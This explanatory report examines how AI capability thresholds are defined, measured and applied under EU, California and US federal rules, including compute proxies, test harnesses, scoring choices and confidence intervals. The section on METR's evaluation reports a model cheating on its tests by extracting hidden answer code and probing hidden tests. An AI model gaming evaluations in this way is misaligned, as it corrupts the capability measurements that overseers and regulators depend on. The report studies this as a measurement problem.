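# Capability thresholds in AI regulation: who defines them, who measures them and who may see them

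## What a capability threshold is and what it is made of

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model at which the company that develops it takes on extra duties. The ability is usually a dangerous one, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The duties vary by law and may include publishing a safety plan or notifying a regulator. Since 2023, the European Union, California and the US federal government have all adopted rules based on such levels, or on a quantity that stands in for them. The rules apply to the few companies that build the largest general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, like those behind ChatGPT.

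These rules use much of the same vocabulary but work quite differently. EU law specifies a number, and a code of practice under that law asks companies to set further, measurable levels for each serious risk. California requires its largest developers to write their own thresholds. A presidential order of June 2026 leaves the threshold to be set through a classified testing process.

### Why regulators draw a line

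The danger from AI models rises gradually. A model slightly better than its predecessor at finding software flaws is slightly more useful to a criminal, and no single point separates safe models from unsafe ones. But a legal duty, such as filing a report, either applies to a company or does not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) identifies this mismatch as the basic imperfection of every threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill.

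Regulators in other fields accept the same mismatch. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets count as "systemically important" and get closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, while businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue are exempt from some federal record-keeping duties. A bank with $249 billion can still cause harm, and both thresholds misclassify some cases near the line. Regulators accept this because the thresholds let the Federal Reserve concentrate on a few banks and spare small businesses some paperwork.

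### The five parts of a threshold rule

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule: compare some quantity with a set value, and give more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. That is enough for the arithmetic. For comparing AI laws it helps to add what the quantity is meant to be evidence of, who does the comparing, and what exactly follows. An invented rule has all of this in one sentence:

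> A developer must notify the government 30 days before releasing an AI model that can break into computer systems without human help. A model is considered able to do this if it solves at least 60 of the 100 exercises in the National Intrusion Test, which the national cyber agency runs.

The parts are:

- the capability named: breaking into computer systems without human help
- the measure: the number of exercises solved
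- the cut-off: 60
- the decision-maker: the cyber agency, which runs the test and declares the result
- the consequence: notice to the government 30 days before release

A legislature can produce a very different law by changing only one of these five parts. If the developer runs the test instead of the agency, the number is still 60, but the company that would be subject to the duty now decides how hard to test its own model. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that a rule may fail when regulated companies alone decide whether it covers them, because so many do nothing.

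If the legislature instead deletes the cut-off and applies the duty to any model that is "dangerously good" at breaking in, the developer and the government can disagree in good faith about every model. If the agency keeps the cut-off but hides the exercises, developers can no longer train their models to pass or fail that particular test, but they also can no longer predict the outcome.

In practice, lawmakers have most often replaced the measure. Replacing the 100 exercises with the amount of computation used in training makes the rule much easier to apply, but the rule then covers a very large model that is useless to a burglar and misses a small one built for burglary.

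### Training compute as a proxy

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its outputs, and training compute is the total number of operations this takes. The totals are so large that laws write them as powers of ten. The number 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as large.

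A developer can work out the total in advance from the hardware it plans to use:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

Suppose a hypothetical training run uses 20,000 chips for 100 days, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40 per cent of that peak. Together the chips perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second. The run passes 10^25 operations on its fifteenth day and ends at about 7 × 10^25. The developer knows all this when it books the chips, before the model exists.

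Recital 112 of the EU's AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Recital 112*, states that training takes considerable planning, including the upfront allocation of computing resources. A provider must therefore notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold, even if training has not finished.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that it would be more direct to tie scrutiny to specific capabilities and risks. He objects that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even after they have released it, and by then someone may have misused or stolen it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says compute thresholds are popular mainly because they are an easy way to identify systems of concern early, if imperfectly.

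People dispute how imperfect a measure compute is, but nobody in the debate treats it as the same thing as capability. Even the EU's own text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, calls it only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Bommasani and colleagues collect the reasons for caution. Models for different kinds of material, such as text and video, use vastly different amounts of compute. Training methods improve, so the same ability takes fewer operations each year. Developers have also moved some computation from training to use, where a model works longer on its answer, and a count of training operations misses that work. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. The small model can pick up much of the large one's ability, and it is unclear how much of the large one's compute should count toward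 the small one's total. Finally, the count is the same whether a developer keeps a model in a laboratory or gives it to millions of people.

The EU and California have different rules for counting computation, so the same model could have a different total under each. The EU recital includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data. California's SB 53 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the AGORA database of AI laws) lists the original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data.

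Belfield's case for compute also assumes, as he says openly, that more compute will keep producing more capable models. He writes that significant algorithmic improvements would make his proposals much less compelling. The objections above are partly reports that this has begun to happen. They apply less to a modest use of compute, in which a regulator uses the figure only to choose which models to examine and relies on other evidence for the findings. Bommasani and colleagues limit compute to this role as an initial filter, and cite Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) in support.

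### Where 10^25 and 10^26 come from

The higher figure entered US policy as a placeholder. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models would fall under new reporting duties and to update that definition regularly (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Secretary did so, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The gap suggests that the drafters did not expect the same amount of compute to be equally dangerous in every field. Developers of covered models had to report their training plans, their protections against model theft, and the results of their safety tests.

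President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service records in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But California reused the order's figure and the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" in SB 53, enacted in September 2025.

The EU chose the lower figure. The law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). A provider may try to rebut this presumption by showing from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

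The American threshold is ten times the EU one, which is enough to change how a model is regulated. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one. GPT-4 would therefore have been presumed dangerous enough for special duties in the EU, but the interim American rule would not have covered it. Neither the order nor the recital explains why its threshold is set at that particular power of ten.

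### How the California report sorts thresholds

Bommasani and colleagues group thresholds by what they measure, and illustrate each group from another field of law:

- Developer-level thresholds look at the company. US workplace-safety rules partly exempt firms with at most 10 employees from keeping injury logs.
- Cost-level thresholds look at the resources spent on a model. Training compute belongs here, and so does the $100 million training cost that SB 1047 would have used.
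- Model-level thresholds look at how the finished model performs on tests. The parallel is the US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products, which laboratories check.
- Impact-level thresholds look at use after release. The EU's Digital Services Act puts heavier duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Strictly speaking, a capability threshold is a model-level threshold, and thresholds in the other groups are proxies for it or serve different aims. The California report advises choosing a threshold based on the law's aim. A law meant to spare start-ups can reasonably use number of employees or revenue, while a law against misuse should use what models can do.

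It finds generic developer-level thresholds undesirable for AI, because small companies can build influential and risky models (DeepSeek is its example) and because a threshold based on head count would cover huge firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. It also argues that training compute should not be used as the only threshold. It calls thresholds based on risk evaluations or observed impact "promising", but it is unclear which evaluations can be trusted, and developers who release models openly may not know who uses them.

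The California report divides the practical part of the difficulty into when a quantity becomes known, how easy it is to measure, and whether an outsider can verify it. Compute is known early and is easy to measure, but an outsider can verify it only with some view into the data centres. Test results arrive late, and experts still disagree about how to produce them, but an outsider who has access to the model and knows what the test was can repeat it.

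The March 2025 draft received over 60 submissions. The people who commented on compute thresholds all acknowledged significant flaws in them, but some thought them useful and necessary, while others wanted the draft to dismiss them more harshly.

SB 53 followed three months after the final version of the California report, and a California State Assembly committee analysis describes the bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. The law follows them only loosely in one respect, because its fullest duties depend partly on revenue, which is a property of the developer. Those duties fall on developers that have passed 10^26 operations and whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The legislature's stated reason was to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the report would allow a revenue test for that purpose. But the test also lets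 a small company with a dangerous model escape the duty to write thresholds, as the report warned. The legislature partly acknowledges this in its findings, which say that such companies may pose catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

### Three arrangements

The EU's code of practice is an example of the first arrangement, a required and measurable level. Companies that sign it set systemic risk tiers, which are levels defined by model capabilities, and must state them in measurable terms.

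California has the second kind of threshold, one that is required but undefined. According to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The law does not set the level of any threshold, and the figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million only determine which developers must have one.

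The third is a secret level. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmarking process for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not define that term, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in July 2026. This level is a borderline case of a capability threshold, because the framework for developers is voluntary and the designation alone does not oblige them to do anything.

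The table shows who fills each part of the rule. For California it describes the thresholds inside a developer's own framework.

| Part | European Union: AI Act and code of practice | California: SB 53 | US federal government: Executive Order 14409 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability named | The Act names high-impact capabilities; signatories of the code define capabilities for each tier | The developer, within the catastrophic risks that the statute lists | The President: advanced cyber capabilities |
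| Measure | The Act uses training compute, and the Commission may add benchmarks; signatories choose measures for their tiers | The developer | Federal agencies, in a classified process |
| Cut-off | The Act sets 10^25 operations, which the Commission may amend; signatories set the tiers | The developer | The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials |
| Decision-maker | The Commission on systemic-risk status; signatories first assess their own models against the tiers | The developer | The NSA Director, after the same consultation |
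| Consequence | The Act imposes extra duties; signatories commit to measures for each tier | The developer writes its own mitigations; the Attorney General may seek up to $1 million per violation if it does not follow them | The order offers a voluntary framework, with government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |

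## How a capability is measured and a cut-off drawn

To set the measure and the cut-off for a threshold rule, someone has to express a feared harm as a number. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives a cybersecurity example in which an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI model, and fears that the model could help software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure.

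The official first narrows the harm. In the example, the official counts only attacks by people who already work at the site, within the official's jurisdiction and over the next year. This choice determines which of a model's abilities matter. Such an employee can already program and knows the site, so a model's help with either adds little danger. But the employee lacks the skill of lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to the next inside a network while still running malicious code. Gekker and colleagues therefore test for that skill. They suggest a threshold of 10% success, where success means that the model's code moves through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server.

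An official who feared expert hackers would need a different test, perhaps of whether the model can find previously unknown software flaws. The same model could then fall on the other side of the cut-off.

On this account, a good threshold is easy to measure and corresponds closely to the harm. Experts who see the results should also be able to agree on whether the model has crossed it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly recommends that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a risk threshold. Companies' own thresholds are often too vague for that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic defined only one of its thresholds numerically and did not explain how it would measure that one.

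Even the 10% figure doesn't determine what tools the model gets, how long it may work, how many attempts the testers make, or what they do if the model cheats. Gekker and colleagues deliberately leave the number of runs and similar limits to the wider risk assessment. In results that three testing organisations published in 2026, such details changed the answer.

### Choosing the tasks

Testers can't let a model attack a real power station, so they need tasks that stand in for the attack. In cybersecurity, they usually use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. These are cheap to run and easy to mark, but they don't always test security skills. Gekker and colleagues point out that CSAW, a contest used in several AI evaluations, includes puzzles about mazes and tree structures that have little to do with security.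 They also describe a model that wrote out a command and its correct output without ever running the command. The model evidently remembered the exercise from its training data, so its success didn't show that it had the skill being tested.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a test that is closer to a real attack. In "The Last Ones", a model must take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. Unlike most companies' networks, the simulated one has no defenders, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claims only that a model that succeeds can attack small, weakly defended systems to which it already has access. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber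 within reach of novices* likewise calls for tests with active defenders.

Unrealistic tasks can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. Leaving out the defenders overstates the danger a model poses to a well-run bank. Many testers also cut the model off from the internet for safety, which understates the danger because a real attacker can search for help.

### Harness and elicitation

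Testers run a model inside a harness, which is the software, tools and memory they give it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, shows how much the harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. The games are harmless, but anyone who tests for dangerous abilities also has to choose a harness.

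ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

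| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

GPT-6 Astra's best scores are 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with reasoning effort set to none, the model scores 34 points higher in OpenAI's harness than it does at maximum effort in the standard one. The 99.9% result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. If a law set a cut-off of 80% on this benchmark without specifying the harness, whether GPT-6 Astra exceeded it would depend on which harness was used.

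ARC Prize now publishes both scores and argues that they measure different things. The standard score compares models under equal conditions, and the other measures how well a model performs with the tools its maker built for it. The second is usually more relevant to a law against misuse, since a determined attacker will use whatever tools are available.

OpenAI announced the higher score, 99.9%, when it launched the model. A company selling a product has good reason to do this, but under a threshold rule a developer that wanted to avoid extra duties would prefer the standard harness. Outsiders can also compare scores wrongly by mistake. According to TNW, many outlets, including TNW itself, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. The new model scored 62.7% on that harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our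 scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already attributed part of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the same two features.

The harness is one part of elicitation, the effort testers make to get the best performance out of a model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes sufficient elicitation a condition for measuring whether a model has reached a threshold. Another part is how long testers let the model work, which they usually limit in tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write.

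McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much larger token budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, though they used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens also added about 12 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, nearly doubling an already generous budget added 0.3 points. A regulator therefore cannot apply one general correction to scores from tests with small token budgets.

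McFadyen and colleagues found that letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five benchmarks where they examined it. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 9 points when the model wasn't told whether its answers were right, and 25 points when it was. A hacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, so cyber tests are arguably more realistic when the model gets this feedback.

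McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models score higher and solve harder tasks when they have large budgets. A test with a fixed small budget can therefore understate the capability of each new generation by more than the last. This is awkward for a law, because consistency would require using the same test every year.

To compare models over time, AISI limits them to 2.5 million tokens for each of its shorter cyber tasks, and it says this understates what they can do. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate the measure it uses to follow the trend. For The Last Ones, it allows 100 million tokens.

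Passing is therefore stronger evidence than failing. A model that does the task without cheating or remembering the answer has the ability, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have had poor tools and too little time. For this reason, McFadyen and colleagues present their results as a lower bound.

### What counts as a success

Evaluators must next choose how to turn what the model did into a score. This was unusually difficult for METR (2026), a research non-profit, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time it would take a skilled human, that the model completes half of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR estimates this by giving the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

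GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as getting a better score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to score its work.

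METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it excludes them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours.

Counting a cheating attempt as a success credits the model with a skill it may lack, while counting it as a failure may hide an ability that the model had no need to use. Throwing the attempts out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The choice also depends on the feared harm. Stealing the answer is a failure if the threshold is on writing software, but if it is on hacking, breaking into the hidden tests looks rather like the ability in question.

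A law covering any model with a time horizon of at least 40 hours would not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual method, but would apply under either of the other two. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. The two higher figures are also far longer than the longest tasks in the test, so they depend on extending a curve past the data.

METR still concluded that the model probably wasn't far ahead of its rivals, and that it didn't meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That seems a reasonable way to form an expert opinion, but it is hard to write into a rule, and some of the evidence came from the company whose model was being tested. OpenAI also had to approve the published report, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

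The choice of scoring rule can decide whether a model crosses a cut-off. For AISI's April 2026 report, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempted The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, ten times. It finished the whole attack in 3 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. Its score is therefore 30% if only finished attacks count, and 69% if every completed step earns credit. If the cut-off were 50%, the model would fall below it under the first rule and above it under the second.

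Gekker and colleagues suggest choosing between these methods based on who would do the harm. If the concern is a model acting alone, an attack it only partly completes has failed. Partial credit makes more sense if the concern is a model assisting a human criminal, because each step it completes helps the criminal.

### How much ten runs can settle

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Under a hypothetical law covering any model that finishes this attack in at least half of its attempts, Mythos Preview would, on a simple reading, have been below the threshold in April and above it in May.

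Ten runs are only a sample, however. The legally relevant figure is the true success rate, the share of runs the model would finish if testers could repeat the exercise indefinitely. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the lower end of the exact (Clopper-Pearson) version is the true rate at which a model would finish 3 or more runs only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which it would finish 3 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

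- 3 of 10 runs: about 7% to 65%
- 6 of 10 runs: about 26% to 88%

Both intervals contain 50%, so neither result settles whether the model is above the cut-off. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would finish 3 or fewer of 10 runs about 17% of the time, and 6 or more about 38% of the time.

These ten-run samples don't establish that the newer checkpoint is better at this attack. If the two were equally good and finished 9 of their 20 runs between them, the newer one would lead by at least this much about 18% of the time by chance. AISI has other evidence of improvement, because the newer checkpoint also finished a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

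In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) consider exact intervals wider than necessary. They prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well for small samples. It gives about 11% to 60% for the April result and 31% to 83% for May, and both ranges still include 50%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) supports their preference. It compared methods on tests with 15 items and found that 95% Wilson intervals contained the true value 95.6% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed results, did so only 69% of the time.

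The textbook formula for the margin of error is simpler:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the observed success rate and n the number of runs. Bowyer and colleagues warn against using this formula for small samples. If a model fails every run, p is zero and so is the margin, which wrongly implies that the model can never succeed. The exact interval for 0 successes in 10 runs goes up to 31%, so ten failures out of ten don't rule out a model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts.

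For planning a larger test in the middle of the range the formula is good enough. Setting p to 0.6 and the margin to 0.1 gives

n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92

so testers need about 92 runs to know a rate of around 60% to within ten points. With a limit of 100 million tokens per run, that could take up to 9.2 billion tokens. It would also be barely enough for the invented law. The interval around an observed 60% would stretch from 50% to 70%, and a model with a true rate of 60% would clearly pass the cut-off in only about half of such tests. To detect it four times out of five, the testers would need about 194 runs.

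Repeated runs of one simulation measure only how well a model does on that simulation. A model could finish The Last Ones every time and still fail on a network with a different layout. AISI's shorter tasks have a similar weakness. Only six of them would take a human expert eight hours or more, and AISI names this as a source of uncertainty in its estimates.

A legislature can prepare for inconclusive results by deciding who must prove what. The invented law covers neither checkpoint of Mythos Preview if the government has to show that a model's success rate is above 50%, but it covers both if the developer has to show that the rate is below 50%. In ten runs, using exact confidence intervals, the government would need at least 9 successes to prove its case, and the developer would need at most 1.

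### The two errors and where they put the cut-off

Any cut-off can produce false positives, which are harmless models that the rule covers, and false negatives, which are dangerous models that it misses. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that people differ in which of these errors they are more willing to tolerate.

Raising the cut-off makes a law cover fewer harmless models but miss more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse. In a simplified example, every dangerous model has a 60% chance of completing a simulated attack on each run, and every harmless one has a 30% chance. Testers run each model ten times, and the law covers any model that completes the attack in at least a set number of runs.

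| Finished runs needed for the law to apply | Harmless models covered | Dangerous models missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 62% | 1% |
| 4 | 35% | 5% |
| 5 | 15% | 17% |
| 6 | 5% | 37% |

If both kinds of model are equally common and both errors are equally bad, the best cut-off in the table is 5, because its two error rates have the lowest sum. If missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as covering a harmless one, the best cut-off is 3, even though the law then covers most of the harmless models. More testing reduces both errors. With 92 runs and a cut-off of 42, each error would occur less than 1% of the time.

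The relative harm of false positives and false negatives depends heavily on what the law requires developers to do with a covered model. If they only have to notify the government, the cut-off can be low, because a false positive wastes a few days of a compliance team's time. A higher cut-off is easier to justify when they have to delay the release, since a false positive then keeps a useful product from everyone who would have used it. A legislature should therefore decide the consequences before it sets the number.

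Flagging too many harmless models can also cause dangerous ones to be missed. Writing about Executive Order 14409 in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Nguyen warns that a broad definition of covered models would exhaust the few people able to evaluate them. Gekker and colleagues add that people may lose trust in a test that is too strict and ignore it when the danger is real. Brundage and colleagues mention one remedy, letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions. The legislature could then set a low cut-off and rely on the regulators to exempt harmless models.

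The right cut-off also depends on how the harm would happen. A criminal who can retry freely doesn't need a reliable tool. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance that at least one works. This supports a low cut-off like the one in Gekker and colleagues' example. The calculation changes against a defended network, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders and end the attack. By the 10% standard, the May result for Mythos Preview is clear enough, since its whole interval lies above 10%. The April interval starts at about 7%, so ten runs would leave some doubt even with a 10% cut-off.

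### The objection that capability does not stay still

Some critics doubt that AI models have stable capabilities to measure. Nguyen writes that frontier AI systems "do not have fixed capability ceilings". Their behaviour changes with further training, the software around them and where people use them, so a model that looks unremarkable in an isolated test could become a powerful cyber tool inside an automated system with access to real networks. He concludes that the government should assess the whole system, including the data and software connected to the model.

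The results above support his factual claims. GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 37 points with a different harness, and Mythos Preview's results changed from one checkpoint to the next. AISI says its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than a rival model because they were looking at results for an early version.

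A rule can name the test conditions instead of referring to capability in the abstract, so that there is something definite to measure. AISI states its results this way. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies to AISI's own setup, with 2.5 million tokens per task, and to tasks that resemble those in its collection. Someone else with the same model and tasks could check that claim. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a curve across a range of computing budgets, with the other test conditions stated. A rule could then set its cut-off at a named point on the curve.

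Testers can also include further training, or fine-tuning, in the test conditions. Brundage and colleagues describe how OpenAI asked outside experts to comment on its risk assessment for gpt-oss, which particularly examined what happens when someone fine-tunes the model to make it more dangerous.

The reply rebuts the claim that no cut-off is possible, but it doesn't show that a model below the cut-off is safe, because an attacker doesn't have to use the harness named in the law. Rule-makers can reduce this risk by requiring tests with strong tools and a large token budget, and by setting the cut-off some way below the level that would be alarming. But someone may still build a better harness a month after the test. Brundage and colleagues propose that safety audit findings should state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Applied to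 a threshold rule, this would require a new test whenever there was a new checkpoint, a major new tool or a larger token budget.

Retesting a model after it changes is feasible if the model stays on its developer's servers, since the developer knows when it changes the model and can control which tools come with it. Once a model is available for anyone to download, other people can fine-tune it and connect it to new software without telling anybody, and no one can order a new test.

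## The European Union: a compute presumption and measurable risk tiers

The EU's compute threshold applies before its risk tiers. The AI Act determines whether a model belongs to a small class with extra duties. For models in that class, signatories of the code of practice then write their risk tiers and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

Northlight, a hypothetical company, plans to train a general-purpose model called Heron with 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU threshold, and to sell access to it in the EU.

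### A definition that moves with the frontier

*Article 3* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and mentions no weapon or crime. The best models would meet the definition even if they were harmless. An unchanged model could also stop meeting it if a rival released a much better one.

The same article defines systemic risk partly by harm. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

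Northlight would still have trouble applying this definition to Heron. It leaves open how many models count as "the most advanced", and whether a model has to match them in everything. Heron might equal the best models at chemistry but be far behind them at programming.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter read the definition narrowly. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, they write in a statement reproduced on the *AI Act Documents* page of EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a website about the law. They had repeatedly told this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

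### Two ways into the class

Under Article 51, in the AI Act Service Desk's text of 27 July 2026, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The presumption for models trained with more than 10^25 operations serves only to establish high-impact capabilities. Article 51 does not specify a benchmark or a score.

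As worded, the European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission once its model has high-impact capabilities, however much compute was used to train it. A company that matched the best models with half the threshold compute would therefore have to notify the Commission. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose models describes the duty only in terms of the compute threshold. A company below the 10^25 threshold already has little reason to look for evidence that its model matches the best ones, and the FAQ gives it no additional reason to do so.

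### Heron's notification and rebuttal

Suppose Northlight books its chips on 1 March for a training run that starts on 1 April. It knows from 1 March that Heron will pass the threshold, so it has until 15 March to notify the Commission. If its chips perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second, as in the earlier example, Heron passes 10^25 operations on 15 April, a month after the notification deadline, and finishes training on 29 April.

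Northlight can use its notification to argue that Heron should stay out of the class. Article 52 describes this as an exception, for which the provider must show that its model presents no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics", even though it meets the requirement. Read literally, the article requires Northlight to concede that Heron is highly capable and then explain why it still presents no systemic risk. The European Commission reads the article more generously in its FAQ and also lets a provider argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities.

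Northlight would probably choose that argument. Belfield estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, was also trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, and the most advanced models have improved a lot since then. But equal compute doesn't mean equal ability, so Northlight also needs test results. Weak testing would help its case, so the Commission would have to check the test harness, the token budget and the choice of rival models.

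The company has the burden of proof. Article 52 requires the Commission to reject its arguments if they are "not sufficiently substantiated". Northlight therefore loses if the results are inconclusive, and the ten-run samples in the previous section suggest that they may well be.

The duties also apply while the provider waits for the Commission's answer. According to the FAQ, they end when the Commission informs the provider that it accepts the provider's arguments. If it rejects them, the duties have applied since the model met the threshold, so Northlight would be unwise to do nothing in the meantime.

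The developer also can't avoid its duties by giving Heron away, because the Act exempts some free and open-source models from part of the paperwork, but not models with systemic risk. If another company fine-tunes Heron, the guidelines treat that company as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Heron, that threshold is about 6.7 × 10^24 operations. Someone could make the model much better at hacking with far less compute. The Commission set the threshold high so that ordinary businesses could adapt models without taking on a developer's duties.

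The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, the Commission has announced that it will base enforcement on the guidelines.

### Designation under Annex XIII

If Northlight trains Heron more efficiently and stops at 9 × 10^24 operations, the presumption no longer applies, but the Commission can still designate Heron as a model with systemic risk under the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts.

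Recital 111, in the AI Act Service Desk's text, gives examples of these criteria:

- the quality or size of the training data
- the number of business users and end users
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its autonomy and scalability
- the tools it has access to

An early question-and-answer page from the European Commission adds evaluations of the model's capabilities. The recital calls for an overall assessment, so the Commission has to weigh the criteria against each other.

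Some of these criteria have little to do with capability. The number of users would put designation partly in the California report's impact-level group, since a model could be designated when an equally capable one with far fewer users is not. This follows from the Act's aim, because a mediocre model that half of Europe's businesses depend on could do widespread damage if it failed.

Northlight can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after a designation, and must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the company must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 offers this route to providers of designated models and does not mention providers whose rebuttals have failed. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

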